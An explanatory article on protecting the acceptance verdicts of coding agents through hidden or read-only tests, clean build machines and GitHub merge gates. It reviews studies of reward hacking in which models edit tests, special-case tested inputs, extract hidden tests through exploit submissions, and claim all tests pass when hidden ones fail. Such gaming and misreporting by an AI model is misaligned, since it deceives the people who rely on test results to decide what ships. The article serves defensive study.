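# Independent verifiers and protected test environments for coding agents

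## Who does the work and who decides that it is accepted

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and repeats until it judges a programming task finished. The acceptance verdict is the decision that the work is good enough to merge, ship or count as solved. A verifier makes that decision or supplies evidence for it, and can be a program that runs tests, a second model or a person. A verifier is independent if the agent cannot influence it. One way to achieve this is a protected test environment, in which someone other than the agent controls the tests and the machine that runs them. In the usual set-up, by contrast, the agent writes the code, often edits the tests too, runs them on a machine it can alter, and reports the outcome.

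### The work cycle, tests and pull requests

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one work cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, the harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files. The harness executes any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends and control returns to the user when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Nothing in the cycle, as Bolin describes it, compares that message with the files on the disk.

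Much of the feedback in the cycle comes from tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A project's tests make up its test suite, and a test runner executes them and prints how many passed and failed. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a typical result, "2 failed, 14 passed", being added to the model's context, where it can influence the next edit.

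A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes, called a patch, into the main version of a project. Other programmers can read it, automatic tests usually run on it, and a maintainer merges or rejects it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, draws on merged pull requests. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the model receives the project as it stood before the fix and the issue, a written description of the problem, but not the human programmer's patch or the tests that came with it. The scorer applies the model's patch, then runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that passed before, which should still pass.

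That arrangement keeps the deciding tests out of the agent's folder, but many others put everything in one place. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking (scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended task), recreates this situation with four files: the problem, a solution template, a list of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can view, edit and run all four, so it can write the expected answers straight into its solution, have the solution look them up in the list, or edit the script so that everything passes. *EvilGenie* holds back a random 30 per cent of the original test cases, up to a maximum of ten, and does not tell the agent they exist.

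### Four powers over a check

Influence over a check consists of four powers that a team can each grant or withhold: reading the check, changing it, running it, and declaring its result. An invented example shows what goes wrong with each.

A company charges 5 per cent tax. Its rule is to calculate the tax on each invoice line, round it to the nearest cent with exact half cents going up, and then add the rounded amounts. A line of €2.50 carries 12.5 cents of tax, so the invoice should show 13 cents. The billing program shows 12 because its rounding function rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, as Python's built-in function does. The company asks a coding agent to correct the rounding and adds that a refund must cancel the original charge to the cent. These two requirements are the acceptance criteria, the written conditions that the work must meet. The test suite has one relevant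 test, an invoice with three lines of €2.50 and an expected tax of 39 cents. The faulty program returns 36.

An agent that can read this test can see that the expected result is 39. It can add a branch to the billing program that returns 39 cents for three lines of €2.50, and leave every other invoice as wrong as before. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists this as visible-test overfitting, where visible tests are those the agent can read and run while it works. *TestJack* (2026), on auditing coding benchmarks, lists the traces it leaves in code: constants that match the expected values, chains of conditions keyed to the exact test inputs, and commands that detect when a test is running. Real cases can be much harder to judge. In one example from *The Verification Horizon*, the agent wrote a condition with a particular visible test in mind, and the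 paper claims only that the patch may overfit. Human programmers also have good reason to read tests, since tests often state the wanted behaviour more exactly than the request does.

An agent that can change the test does not need the special branch. It can replace 39 with 36 in the test, and the unchanged program passes. It can also mark the test to be skipped, or edit the settings so that the runner never picks it up. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, treats weakening an existing test as a sign of reward hacking, along with tampering with the configuration that controls which tests run and how they compare results. A reviewer who reads the patch has a fair chance of noticing a changed number in a test about rounding, but a changed line in a settings file is probably easier to miss.

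Taking this power away has a drawback, though, because a good fix normally includes new tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, includes only pull requests that modified the project's tests. It is also not always clear what counts as tampering. *The Verification Horizon* applies the term to a run on Django, a web framework, in which the agent noted that it did not have to modify the tests and then created a new file in the test folder. The agent changed no existing test, so this looks more like overstepping its limits than faking a passing result.

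An agent needs to run tests to check its work, but each result reveals a little about the expected answer, even if the test is hidden. Suppose the company lets the agent submit as often as it likes and returns only "pass" or "fail". The agent can have the program return 36 cents, then 37, then 38, then 39, and pass on the fourth attempt without implementing a rounding rule. An agent that runs the tests itself also chooses which tests to run and on which machine. If it runs only the tax test, it will not find out that its edit broke the page that prints the invoice. If it has installed an extra library on its own machine, the program may work only there.

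The agent holds the last power, declaring the result, by default. Its closing message can read "rounding corrected, all tests pass" when no run passed or none took place. If the company relies on that message, the agent is deciding whether its own work is accepted. *FrogNano* has one category for a success claim with no passing run in the visible record and another for a new test that cannot fail. For the invoices, such a test might call the tax function twice and check that the two answers agree. The paper reports both behaviours but does not count them as final signals of reward hacking. That makes sense for a system that trains on test outcomes, but when a person merges a change after reading the agent's message, an untrue claim can do as much damage as an edited test.

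### Wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict is either a false acceptance, which passes work that does not meet the request, or a false rejection, which fails work that does. All the damage to the invoices so far has come from false acceptances, and nearly all of it was caused by interference, in which the agent altered the check or wrote code to satisfy the check rather than the request.

Protection is aimed at interference. Protected tests are tests that the agent cannot change, whether or not it can read them. Hidden tests are tests whose source it cannot read, although it may get to know their results. Suppose the company does all of this at once. It keeps the test where the agent can neither read nor change it, runs it once on a clean machine, and takes the result from the runner instead of the agent's message. The agent makes an honest attempt. It replaces the old rounding function with a common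 recipe, which adds half a cent and drops to the whole cent below:

r(x) = ⌊x + 0.5⌋

For a line with 12.5 cents of tax, this gives 13, so three lines give 39 and the hidden test passes. A refund of the same line has a tax of −12.5 cents. Adding a half gives −12, which is already a whole number, so the customer who paid 13 cents gets 12 back. The company had asked for refunds that cancel the charge, r(−x) = −r(x), but nobody had written a test that included a refund.

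This false acceptance involved no interference, and more protection would not have stopped it. It happened because the test suite does not cover the request. Holding back some of the cases, as *EvilGenie* does, would catch a program that returns 39 for one invoice, but it would not catch the refund error unless someone had thought of refunds when writing the cases. *TestJack* describes a more extreme version, in which the few functions that the tests call work, but everything else named in the specification is missing or a stub. Brand and Denain note that a patch in SWE-bench Verified can likewise pass the provided tests and still introduce bugs that those tests do not cover, so scores may be too high.

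False rejection comes from the opposite fault, a test that requires something the request never mentioned. If the company's hidden test calls a function named `round_half_up`, and the agent has written a correct function under another name, the work fails. Protecting the test can make this problem worse, because the agent can neither read the test to find the name nor fix it. What a request covers is sometimes debatable. Brand and Denain found a SWE-bench task whose issue mentions a failure with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. They counted the task as faulty but called their standard strict, because a programmer fixing the hours might be expected to think of the minutes.

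### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, and the attempt showed how much can depend on the verdict. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the model spends working on it.

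METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task length. The model then attempts each task six times. METR searches these runs for reward hacks with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several human reviewers check the suspicious runs and decide their final scores, which may differ from the automatic ones. METR uses the final scores to fit a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The horizon is the length at which that probability is 50 per cent.

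METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three treatments of such runs.

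| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Every row uses the same model and the same runs and differs only in how the cheating is treated, yet the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the doubtful runs is not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect where the curve falls to a half, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours.

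METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, which rules out the two larger figures. The smallest depends on how many of the cheating runs the reviewers caught, since any they missed were counted as successes. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. To judge what the model could do, METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an update in November has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite.

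METR's own independence was also limited. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, so the model's developer had some control over the published result. METR says that both sides understood the review to be about confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that were based on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

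## Experiments that took away the agent's power over its tests

Two experiments took away some of the agent's control over a check and counted how often it still got a false pass. The first used tests for ordinary programs and found that the restrictions also led to a loss of honest work. The second used a script that scores machine-learning models and found that the restrictions increased running time.

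### Tests that a correct program must fail

Counting cheats is usually slow because honest and dishonest programs can both pass the tests, so someone has to read the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this reading by giving models tasks whose tests contradict the request. A program that follows the request fails, so every pass is a cheat and a model's pass rate is its cheating rate.

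In the invoice example, three lines of €2.50 should carry 39 cents of tax. An impossible version of that task would keep the same request but change the expected value in the test to 40 cents. The agent could stop and point out that the test is wrong. To pass, it would have to break the rounding rule or interfere with the test.

Each task comes in two forms. In the one-off form, a single expected value is wrong. In the conflicting form, the original check stays and a second check gives a different expected output for the same input. An agent might honestly mistake a single wrong value for the real requirement, but a contradiction is much harder to misread that way.

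Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests by changing tests from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench. The second is a collection of self-contained programming problems. Zhong and colleagues ran the altered SWE-bench tests against the human programmer's patch and against an empty patch. They discarded any test that passed in either case, since it was not impossible, which removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off tests and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. Nobody checked the LiveCodeBench tests this way, because those problems had no standard solutions to run. The version of *ImpossibleBench* submitted to the ICLR conference has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each form.

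By default, the agent could read and edit the tests. It could submit up to ten times, and after each attempt it learned which tests had failed. The prompt told it not to edit the tests and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. The researchers chose this wording after many trials aimed at keeping cheating low, so a careless prompt does not explain the cheating rates below.

### Cheating rates by model

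GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. In the paper's overview, the rates for other models were 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54 for Claude Opus 4.1, 48 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 for OpenAI's o3. Honest misreading cannot explain much of this, because the rates on the conflicting tasks were also high, at 54 per cent for GPT-5, 50 for Opus 4.1 and 49 for o3. The models cheated far less on the LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 3 of the 103 one-off problems (2.9 per cent).

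More capable models generally cheated more, though Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely that the researchers had only 13 of its runs to classify from two set-ups of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Models also cheated more on impossible tasks made from easy originals, since an agent in a difficult project has to spend more of its time understanding the code. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released successors, so the percentages may not apply to the agents companies use now.

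Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats into four kinds: editing the tests, altering how values compare, keeping a hidden record so that the same input gives different answers, and writing special cases for the tested inputs. Only the first kind requires the ability to change a test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests made up more than 79 per cent of the cheats by the Claude models and by Qwen3-Coder, an open model. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more varied ways, with each kind accounting for more than 14 per cent of their cheats.

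Some of these cheats still produced good code. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed the fault described in the issue, found that the altered test required something false, corrected the test and said so in its closing message. This counts as a cheat because the prompt had forbidden edits to tests, but a maintainer might well have merged the patch. For the models that mostly edited tests, the cheating rate is therefore a better measure of disobedience than of faulty code. Such edits are still a problem for anyone relying on the tests, because an agent that makes them is deciding whether its own work is accepted.

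### Hidden tests and read-only tests

The researchers next restricted access to the SWE-bench tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero. Much of that drop comes from the design of the experiment, because the wrong value appears only in the test and an agent that cannot read the test has little chance of matching it. The few remaining passes seem to have come mostly from solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests, which is not really cheating.

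The models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks when they could not see the tests. Zhong and colleagues do not separate the possible causes. Some of the loss may come from worse work, because the agent had less information about the wanted behaviour, and some from false rejections, as with the `round_half_up` test in the invoice example. Anyone who hides tests should therefore expect to write the request more carefully.

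Read-only access avoided this loss. The agent could see the tests, but the scorer restored the original files before the deciding run, so edits to them didn't affect the result. Honest performance recovered, and cheating fell sharply for models such as Opus 4.1 that had relied on editing. Models could still write special cases into the program or distort comparisons. The paper recommends either arrangement. The choice seems to depend on whether a team worries more about code fitted to the tests or about rejecting good work.

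Being able to run the tests had a smaller effect. On average across all the models, repeated submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

### What a prompt can do and what it cannot

Changing a prompt is easier than changing permissions, and in one part of the experiment it was very effective. The researchers gave the models four different prompts for the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which forbade changes to the tests. The loosest asked for a function that met the specification and passed all tests, and the next dropped the request to pass the tests. The third asked the model to examine the tests critically and said that a correct implementation was more important than passing flawed tests. The strictest told the model to stop when a test contradicted the specification,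 and not to shape the code to the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent with loose wording to 1 per cent with strict wording. The four prompts made no statistically significant difference to honest performance.

The same approach did much less on the SWE-bench tasks:

| Conflicting tasks from | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | loose prompt | 92% |
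| LiveCodeBench | strictest prompt | 1% |
| SWE-bench | looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench | strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench | strict prompt and a way to hand over to a person | 9% |

The strictest prompt also worked better for some models than for others. It reduced GPT-5's cheating rate to 1 per cent on LiveCodeBench tasks, but o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time on the same tasks.

Instructions influence a model alongside everything else in its prompt, including reports of failed tests, which can outweigh them. In one run reproduced in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 wrote a correct solution, identified the one failing test as self-contradictory, noted that it must not modify tests, and submitted the correct solution. After five failed attempts, it changed the program so that the contradictory test passed. It never edited the test file, so it followed the most emphatic part of its instructions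 but ignored the rest.

The last row of the table suggests that the set-up was partly to blame. By default, the agents had to complete a fixed number of turns and received another failure report after each unsuccessful submission, even though their instructions were to stop. When the researchers let an agent end the run by flagging the task for a person, o3's rate fell from 49 to 12 per cent, with a relatively small loss of honest performance. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option is worth providing, but it works only if the agent chooses to use it.

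An enforced permission does not depend on that choice. If the scorer restores the original tests, an edit to them has no effect, whichever model made it and whatever its prompt said. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare instruction and enforcement directly. The instruction was a 278-word rules file like those teams put in projects for agents to read. The enforcement was a gate, a model-free filter that blocked the agent's requests to a simulated service if they were on a fixed list. Some tasks gave the agent a reason to make a forbidden request, such as a destructive shortcut.

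With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests they sent. In runs with no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 cases. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, every run with the rules file at these boundaries, and every run with no file, also had the gate. The study therefore cannot show whether the rules made agents less likely to try.

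Dhuri's study did show, though, that agents can read the same instruction very differently. On separate programming tasks, two of the rules conflicted. One told the agent to require a special key on requests that someone might send twice, and the other told it to implement exactly what the task asked. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode followed the task. Codex CLI added the key requirement, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading was defensible and that a better-worded instruction file might have prevented the drop.

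Instructions are still useful. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which one added sentence raised the share of choices where agents followed the existing code instead of an outdated rules file from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. Dhuri also cites ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with ContextCov and 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt. Enforcement also has a limit, because a gate blocks only what someone has listed in advance. A team can easily list the test files that an agent must not change, but it cannot list "code written to fit the tests" in the same way, because that is not a file or an address. If the team lets the agent read its tests, it has to rely on instructions and later checks to deal with such code.

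### Locking the score and the test data

The second experiment concerns agents that build machine-learning models. Such an agent edits the training code, trains a model and runs an evaluation script, which tests the model on data kept apart from training and prints a score. If the script and the test data are both in the agent's folder, the agent can get a false score by altering the script or by letting the training code read the test data, which could expose the model to the answers before the test.

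Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built three tasks of this sort: classifying credit risks, images and the sentiment of sentences. They ran them under four regimes:

- In the mutable regime, nothing is protected.
- With the evaluator locked, the agent can still edit the script in its folder, but the score comes from a clean copy kept elsewhere. The system also records whether the agent's copy has changed.
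- With test data denied, training code that tries to open the test data gets an error, while the evaluation script stays open to editing.
- The full lock combines both defences.

A scripted attacker then tried both routes. The researchers ran it 120 times per regime with each of two language models, and the results were identical with both. The table gives the number of successful attacks for one model.

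| Regime | Altered evaluation succeeded | Use of test data succeeded | Either succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Evaluator locked | 0 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Test data denied | 120 of 120 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each defence always blocked one route and left the other open. If a team had protected only the evaluator, the score would be calculated correctly but would still be unreliable, because the model would have trained on the test data. Reading and changing a coding test are likewise separate powers, so blocking one does not block the other.

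The increase in running time depended on what the agent did. A control agent that made no edits took about 2 per cent longer under the full lock than in the mutable regime. For agents that were trying to improve the model, locking the evaluator added roughly 25 to 31 per cent to the median running time, with or without the ban on test data. The ban alone added only a few per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the 25 to 31 per cent increase to additional evaluation rounds and trusted calculations. The 2 per cent figure is therefore a minimum and a poor basis for planning real work.

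The detectors raised no false alarms in the control runs under any regime. In the mutable regime, however, the reported score differed from the trusted one in 11 of 240 runs, although nobody had edited anything. The system labelled these runs inconclusive. An alarm that treated every mismatch as cheating would have flagged them wrongly.

### How much of the second result was built in

The zeros in the table confirm that the software did what its designers intended, but they are not evidence that agents tried to get round the lock and failed. With the evaluator locked, the system sets the reported score equal to the trusted score, so the two cannot differ, and tampering with the agent's copy cannot succeed by definition. This is a sound way to build a verifier. Repeating a fixed set of scripted attacks 120 times also provides little evidence about attacks outside the script. Atinafu and Cohen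 acknowledge that their threat model leaves out escapes from the operating system's protections and that their file logging can miss some reads. They propose stronger enforcement as future work.

The researchers gave two types of agent no attack script, only an ordinary request to improve the score, with no suggestion to tamper. Half of the runs included an attempt to change the evaluation, and none included a logged attempt to use the test data. In the two regimes with an editable evaluator, half of the runs ended with a compromised score. Reported scores in those regimes tended to be higher than the trusted ones, so at least some of the edits inflated the score.

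That rate of one half may only reflect the mix of agents that the researchers chose. Each model completed 240 runs per regime, 120 with each of two agent types, and the paper gives a combined rate of 0.5. The same rate would result if one type edited the evaluator every time and the other never did. If each run were an independent coin toss, exactly 120 edits in 240 runs would occur only about one time in twenty, yet the paper gives this rate for both models. The figure may be rounded, since the abstract says approximately 50 per cent, but the paper does not give separate rates for the two types, so the suspicion of such a split remains. If there was one, adding a third type that left the script alone would have cut the rate to 33 per cent.

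The models were also small and years behind those in current coding agents. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 7 billion. A weak model may rewrite an evaluation script because it is confused about which file to improve, and the study counts any patch to that script as an attempt. Larger models might do this less often or more skilfully. The finding that the two routes are separate and each needs its own protection carries over best, because it doesn't depend on a language model.

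### Tampering on ordinary tasks

Both experiments made cheating unusually attractive or unusually easy to count. In *ImpossibleBench*, unlike in a normal programming task, no honest solution could pass. Dhuri's study offers a comparison, because its main tasks were ordinary and agents could complete them honestly. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model added features to small web applications in three steps each. Dhuri hid one set of tests from the agents but let them edit the tests in the project itself.

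The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. A screen for tampering checked for three signs: a deleted assertion (a line that states what a result must be) in an existing test file, a new marker telling the runner to skip a test, and a version of the code that passed the agent's tests but failed the project's original ones. The screen flagged 45 steps, all for deleted assertions, which totaled 101 lines. It found neither of the other two signs.

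The absence of such cases is the strongest part of the evidence, because it means the deleted lines had not hidden a failure that the original tests would have caught. An agent can have a good reason to delete an assertion, for example when a new feature changes the old behaviour. However, the comparison covers only the original tests, so it would not reveal an agent weakening a test it had added earlier.

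The tasks were also easy. Without the rules file, the agents passed 98.2 per cent of the hidden tests on average, so they rarely faced a failing test that they could not fix honestly. The applications had about 60 to 125 lines of code, and each combination of agent, task and file counted once. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete with all tests passing while more than half of the hidden tests failed. It did so without tampering. Its own tests did pass, because they checked the key requirement that it had added.

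A different shortcut was also rare in work on larger projects. NIST, the US standards institute, examined runs on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks for cases in which a model had looked up a newer published version of the code it was supposed to fix. It identified two, both by o3, and none by GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. GPT-5 had passed 76 per cent of the one-off impossible tasks. The two studies looked for different behaviour, so their rates do not contradict each other, but they show that a rate measured under pressure can be much higher than the rate of one shortcut in ordinary work. The low figures may not hold generally, since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often on tasks that could be solved honestly, many of them much longer than Dhuri's.

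## A merge gate that the agent cannot change

When the scorer in *ImpossibleBench* restored the original tests before the deciding run, the agents' edits to those tests had no effect. A company can get the same protection in an ordinary project through its merge gate, the set of checks that must pass before a change enters the main version of the code. GitHub, where many teams store code and review changes, provides most of the features this requires, but some of its default settings leave gaps, which matter more when the contributor is an agent that can edit almost everything in the project.

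In the invoice program example, a person approves the criteria for the correction, and the agent writes the code on its own branch. A separate service then tests that code on a clean machine with trusted tests and attaches its verdict to the exact version it tested. GitHub blocks the merge of any version that has no passing verdict.

### Before the agent starts

The company's two requirements conflict if "up" means towards the higher number, because a refund of −12.5 cents then becomes −12 and does not cancel the charge. Someone in billing should settle the matter in writing before the agent starts. If halves move away from zero, the rule is

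r(x) = sign(x) · ⌊|x| + 0.5⌋

where sign(x) is 1 for a charge and −1 for a refund. The refunded line then has a tax of −13 cents, as the company wanted. The same person can approve a protected test that refunds an invoice with three such lines and expects −39 cents.

An agent that sets its own criteria can always meet them, so fixing the criteria in advance takes away part of its power to declare the result. If the company skips this step, the agent has to choose what "up" means. It may choose wrongly in good faith, write a test that expects −12 and pass it. The agent must also be unable to change the approved text. If that text is a file in the project, the verifier should read the copy in the main version and ignore the one in the agent's branch.

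The agent should work under its own account and on its own branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main version untouched, so that it cannot change the trusted tests directly or approve its own work. GitHub sets similar limits on its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which can push changes to only one branch. The agent cannot approve or merge a pull request or mark one as ready for review, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it either. Each of the agent's commits (saved versions of the project) is signed and includes the requester's name and a link to the session log.

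Many agents run on a programmer's computer and use that programmer's account. GitHub then cannot distinguish their actions, so an approval from the account may have come from the agent. The risk is greater with an administrator's account because, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, branch protection rules do not apply to administrators by default. An agent with such an account could merge its rounding fix without any checks. A team that uses agents has good reason to turn on the setting that extends the rules to administrators.

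### Rebuilding the work on a clean machine

After the agent submits a commit, the service starts a new machine and copies only the program's source code from that commit. It leaves behind the libraries the agent installed, the files it compiled and any test reports it saved. The agent therefore does not control the machine that runs the deciding tests. Without this step, the invoice program might pass only because of a library that no customer has or an altered tool that an earlier run left on the machine.

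SLSA, a specification for protecting software from tampering on its way from source code to finished package, gives exact requirements for such a machine. It deals with packages that companies release rather than with test verdicts, but the requirements carry over well. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Against mistakes, but the record is trivial to forge |
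| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from them | Against tampering during the build |

Level 0 is meant for development and test builds that are made and run on the same machine, such as unit tests. A coding agent tests its work this way during its own cycle.

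At level 3, every build gets a new environment that disappears afterwards. Builds that run at the same time must not be able to influence each other, and no build may put false entries into a cache (a store of reusable results) that another build reads. For the invoice program, this means that nothing from the agent's first submission can affect the test of its second. However, the requirement covers only influences that the build instructions don't specify, so an agent that can write those instructions can add any influence it likes. SLSA does not prevent a company from running a risky build on a secure platform.

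The service therefore takes the tests, the list of libraries and the build settings from a trusted version of the project, so the agent cannot change the check. An agent that has replaced 39 with 36 in the tax test gains nothing, because the service never uses that copy. The service should discard the whole submitted test folder and put the trusted one in its place. Some test runners automatically load any helper file they find in that folder, and overwriting only the known test files would leave behind any helper the agent had added. If the rounding fix needs a new library, a person can approve it separately and add it to the trusted list.

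A GitHub workflow is a file of instructions for automatic checks, normally stored in the same project as the code. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the ordinary check on a pull request uses the workflow file from a merge of the submitted changes with the main version. If the agent has edited the file, the edited instructions run. An agent could replace the command that runs the invoice tests with one that always succeeds, and the pull request would show a pass.

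One remedy is a second type of workflow, `pull_request_target`. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that, from 8 December 2025, this type would always take both the workflow file and the code from the project's default branch, which is normally the main version. The agent's edits to the workflow file then have no effect, but its rounding fix is also left out, so the workflow has to fetch the submitted code itself. That is risky because the submitted code would then run in a workflow that may have access to passwords and keys.

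It is usually cleaner to keep the workflow in a separate repository. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a rule that lets an organization require a workflow from another repository. Customers on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan can also tie the rule to one exact commit of that workflow. An agent with no access to the other repository cannot change the workflow. The workflow still has to restore the tests, because it protects very little if it runs whatever tests it finds in the submission.

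### From test run to verdict

The service runs all the trusted tests, so the agent can no longer leave out one that its fix would fail. But restored tests are still vulnerable if they run in the same process as the submitted program. The program could read the expected values from memory or disk. It could also alter how the test compares them, which was one of the four kinds of cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. A more secure arrangement runs the invoice program by itself, sends it an invoice and compares the answer on a different machine, so the program cannot read the expected value of 39 cents. This takes more work to set up and suits tests of whole invoices better than tests of small internal functions, so many teams will probably want both arrangements.

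Whoever runs the service must also decide how much it tells the agent after a failure. In the earlier example, an agent could find the right tax by submitting 36, 37, 38 and 39 in turn. *Give the Branch a Fresh Reviewer*, a tutorial from the web-hosting company Vercel, uses a second model as one of the checks and hands the work to a person after two rounds of revision. That limit would stop the guessing before the fourth attempt. It would also send some honest but difficult work to a person, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

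The verdict needs to identify the exact commit. Git, the system that stores the versions, calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so any later edit produces a different identifier. If the service recorded only "rounding fix passed", the agent could submit a correct version, wait for the pass and then push something else. The record should also state which version of the tests the service used, or nobody will be able to repeat the run. A company that ships a compiled program could also test one build and send customers another. The signed record that SLSA requires identifies the finished package by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so the company can check that the build it ships is the one it tested.

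Even with the verdict recorded in this way, the agent can declare the result if it can write the record itself. By default, anyone with write permission for a GitHub repository can set the status of any check. An agent that can push to a branch in the repository normally has that permission, so it could mark its own commit as successful. GitHub can be set to accept the status only from one named application and to block the merge if it comes from anyone else.

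Finally, the team makes the check a requirement for merging. Otherwise, a hurried programmer or an agent with merge rights can ignore the verdict. Even a required check can let a change through untested, because GitHub accepts the statuses "skipped" and "neutral" as well as "successful". Suppose the workflow runs the invoice tests only when the billing folder changes. If the agent corrects a rounding function in a shared folder, GitHub skips the tests and the merge can go ahead. The required check should therefore always run, and it should fail if any of the tests did not run.

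Other people's work can also make a verdict out of date. While the agent corrects the rounding, a colleague may merge a change that sends refunds through a different function. Each change passes on its own, but together they may produce a wrong refund. GitHub's strict setting, the default for required checks, blocks the merge until the agent's branch includes the latest version of main. A busy team can instead use a merge queue, which tests each change together with those ahead of it.

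Human approvals have the same problem when an agent pushes new commits after the review. GitHub can cancel an approval if the changes no longer match what the reviewer saw. It can also keep old approvals but require an approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub recommends cancelling for teams worried that someone might add unreviewed content to an approved pull request, a concern that applies to teams working with agents.

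### Separate credentials and a limited network

The service that posts the verdict needs an account that neither the agent nor the code under test can use. The submitted invoice program runs on the verifier's machine, so if that machine holds the password for posting verdicts, the program can post a passing verdict for itself. SLSA similarly requires that the environment running the user's build steps have no access to the key that signs the build record. The verifier therefore needs two machines, or two well-separated parts of one. The first runs the invoice program and has no passwords. The second starts the first, collects the answers and posts the verdict.

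By default, GitHub runs no workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write permission has reviewed the code and clicked a button to allow them. Teams can turn this off to save time, but then code that no person has reviewed will run in their systems, and the separation between the two machines will be their only protection against it.

With network access, the submitted program could also download a published solution or send hidden tests to a place where the agent can read them before its next attempt. The service can prevent this by fetching the approved libraries first and disconnecting the network before the tests start. SLSA's level 3 does not require this step. SLSA lists "hermetic" builds, which are roughly builds run without network access, only as a possible future requirement because they would need substantial changes to platforms and to each individual build.

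The agent's working environment needs limits too, though for a somewhat different reason. According to GitHub's *Customize the firewall*, the purpose of restricting Copilot's internet access is to prevent leaks. The default settings let the agent download libraries, and a blocked request produces a warning on the pull request, which is a useful sign to the reviewer that the agent tried to reach something outside its task.

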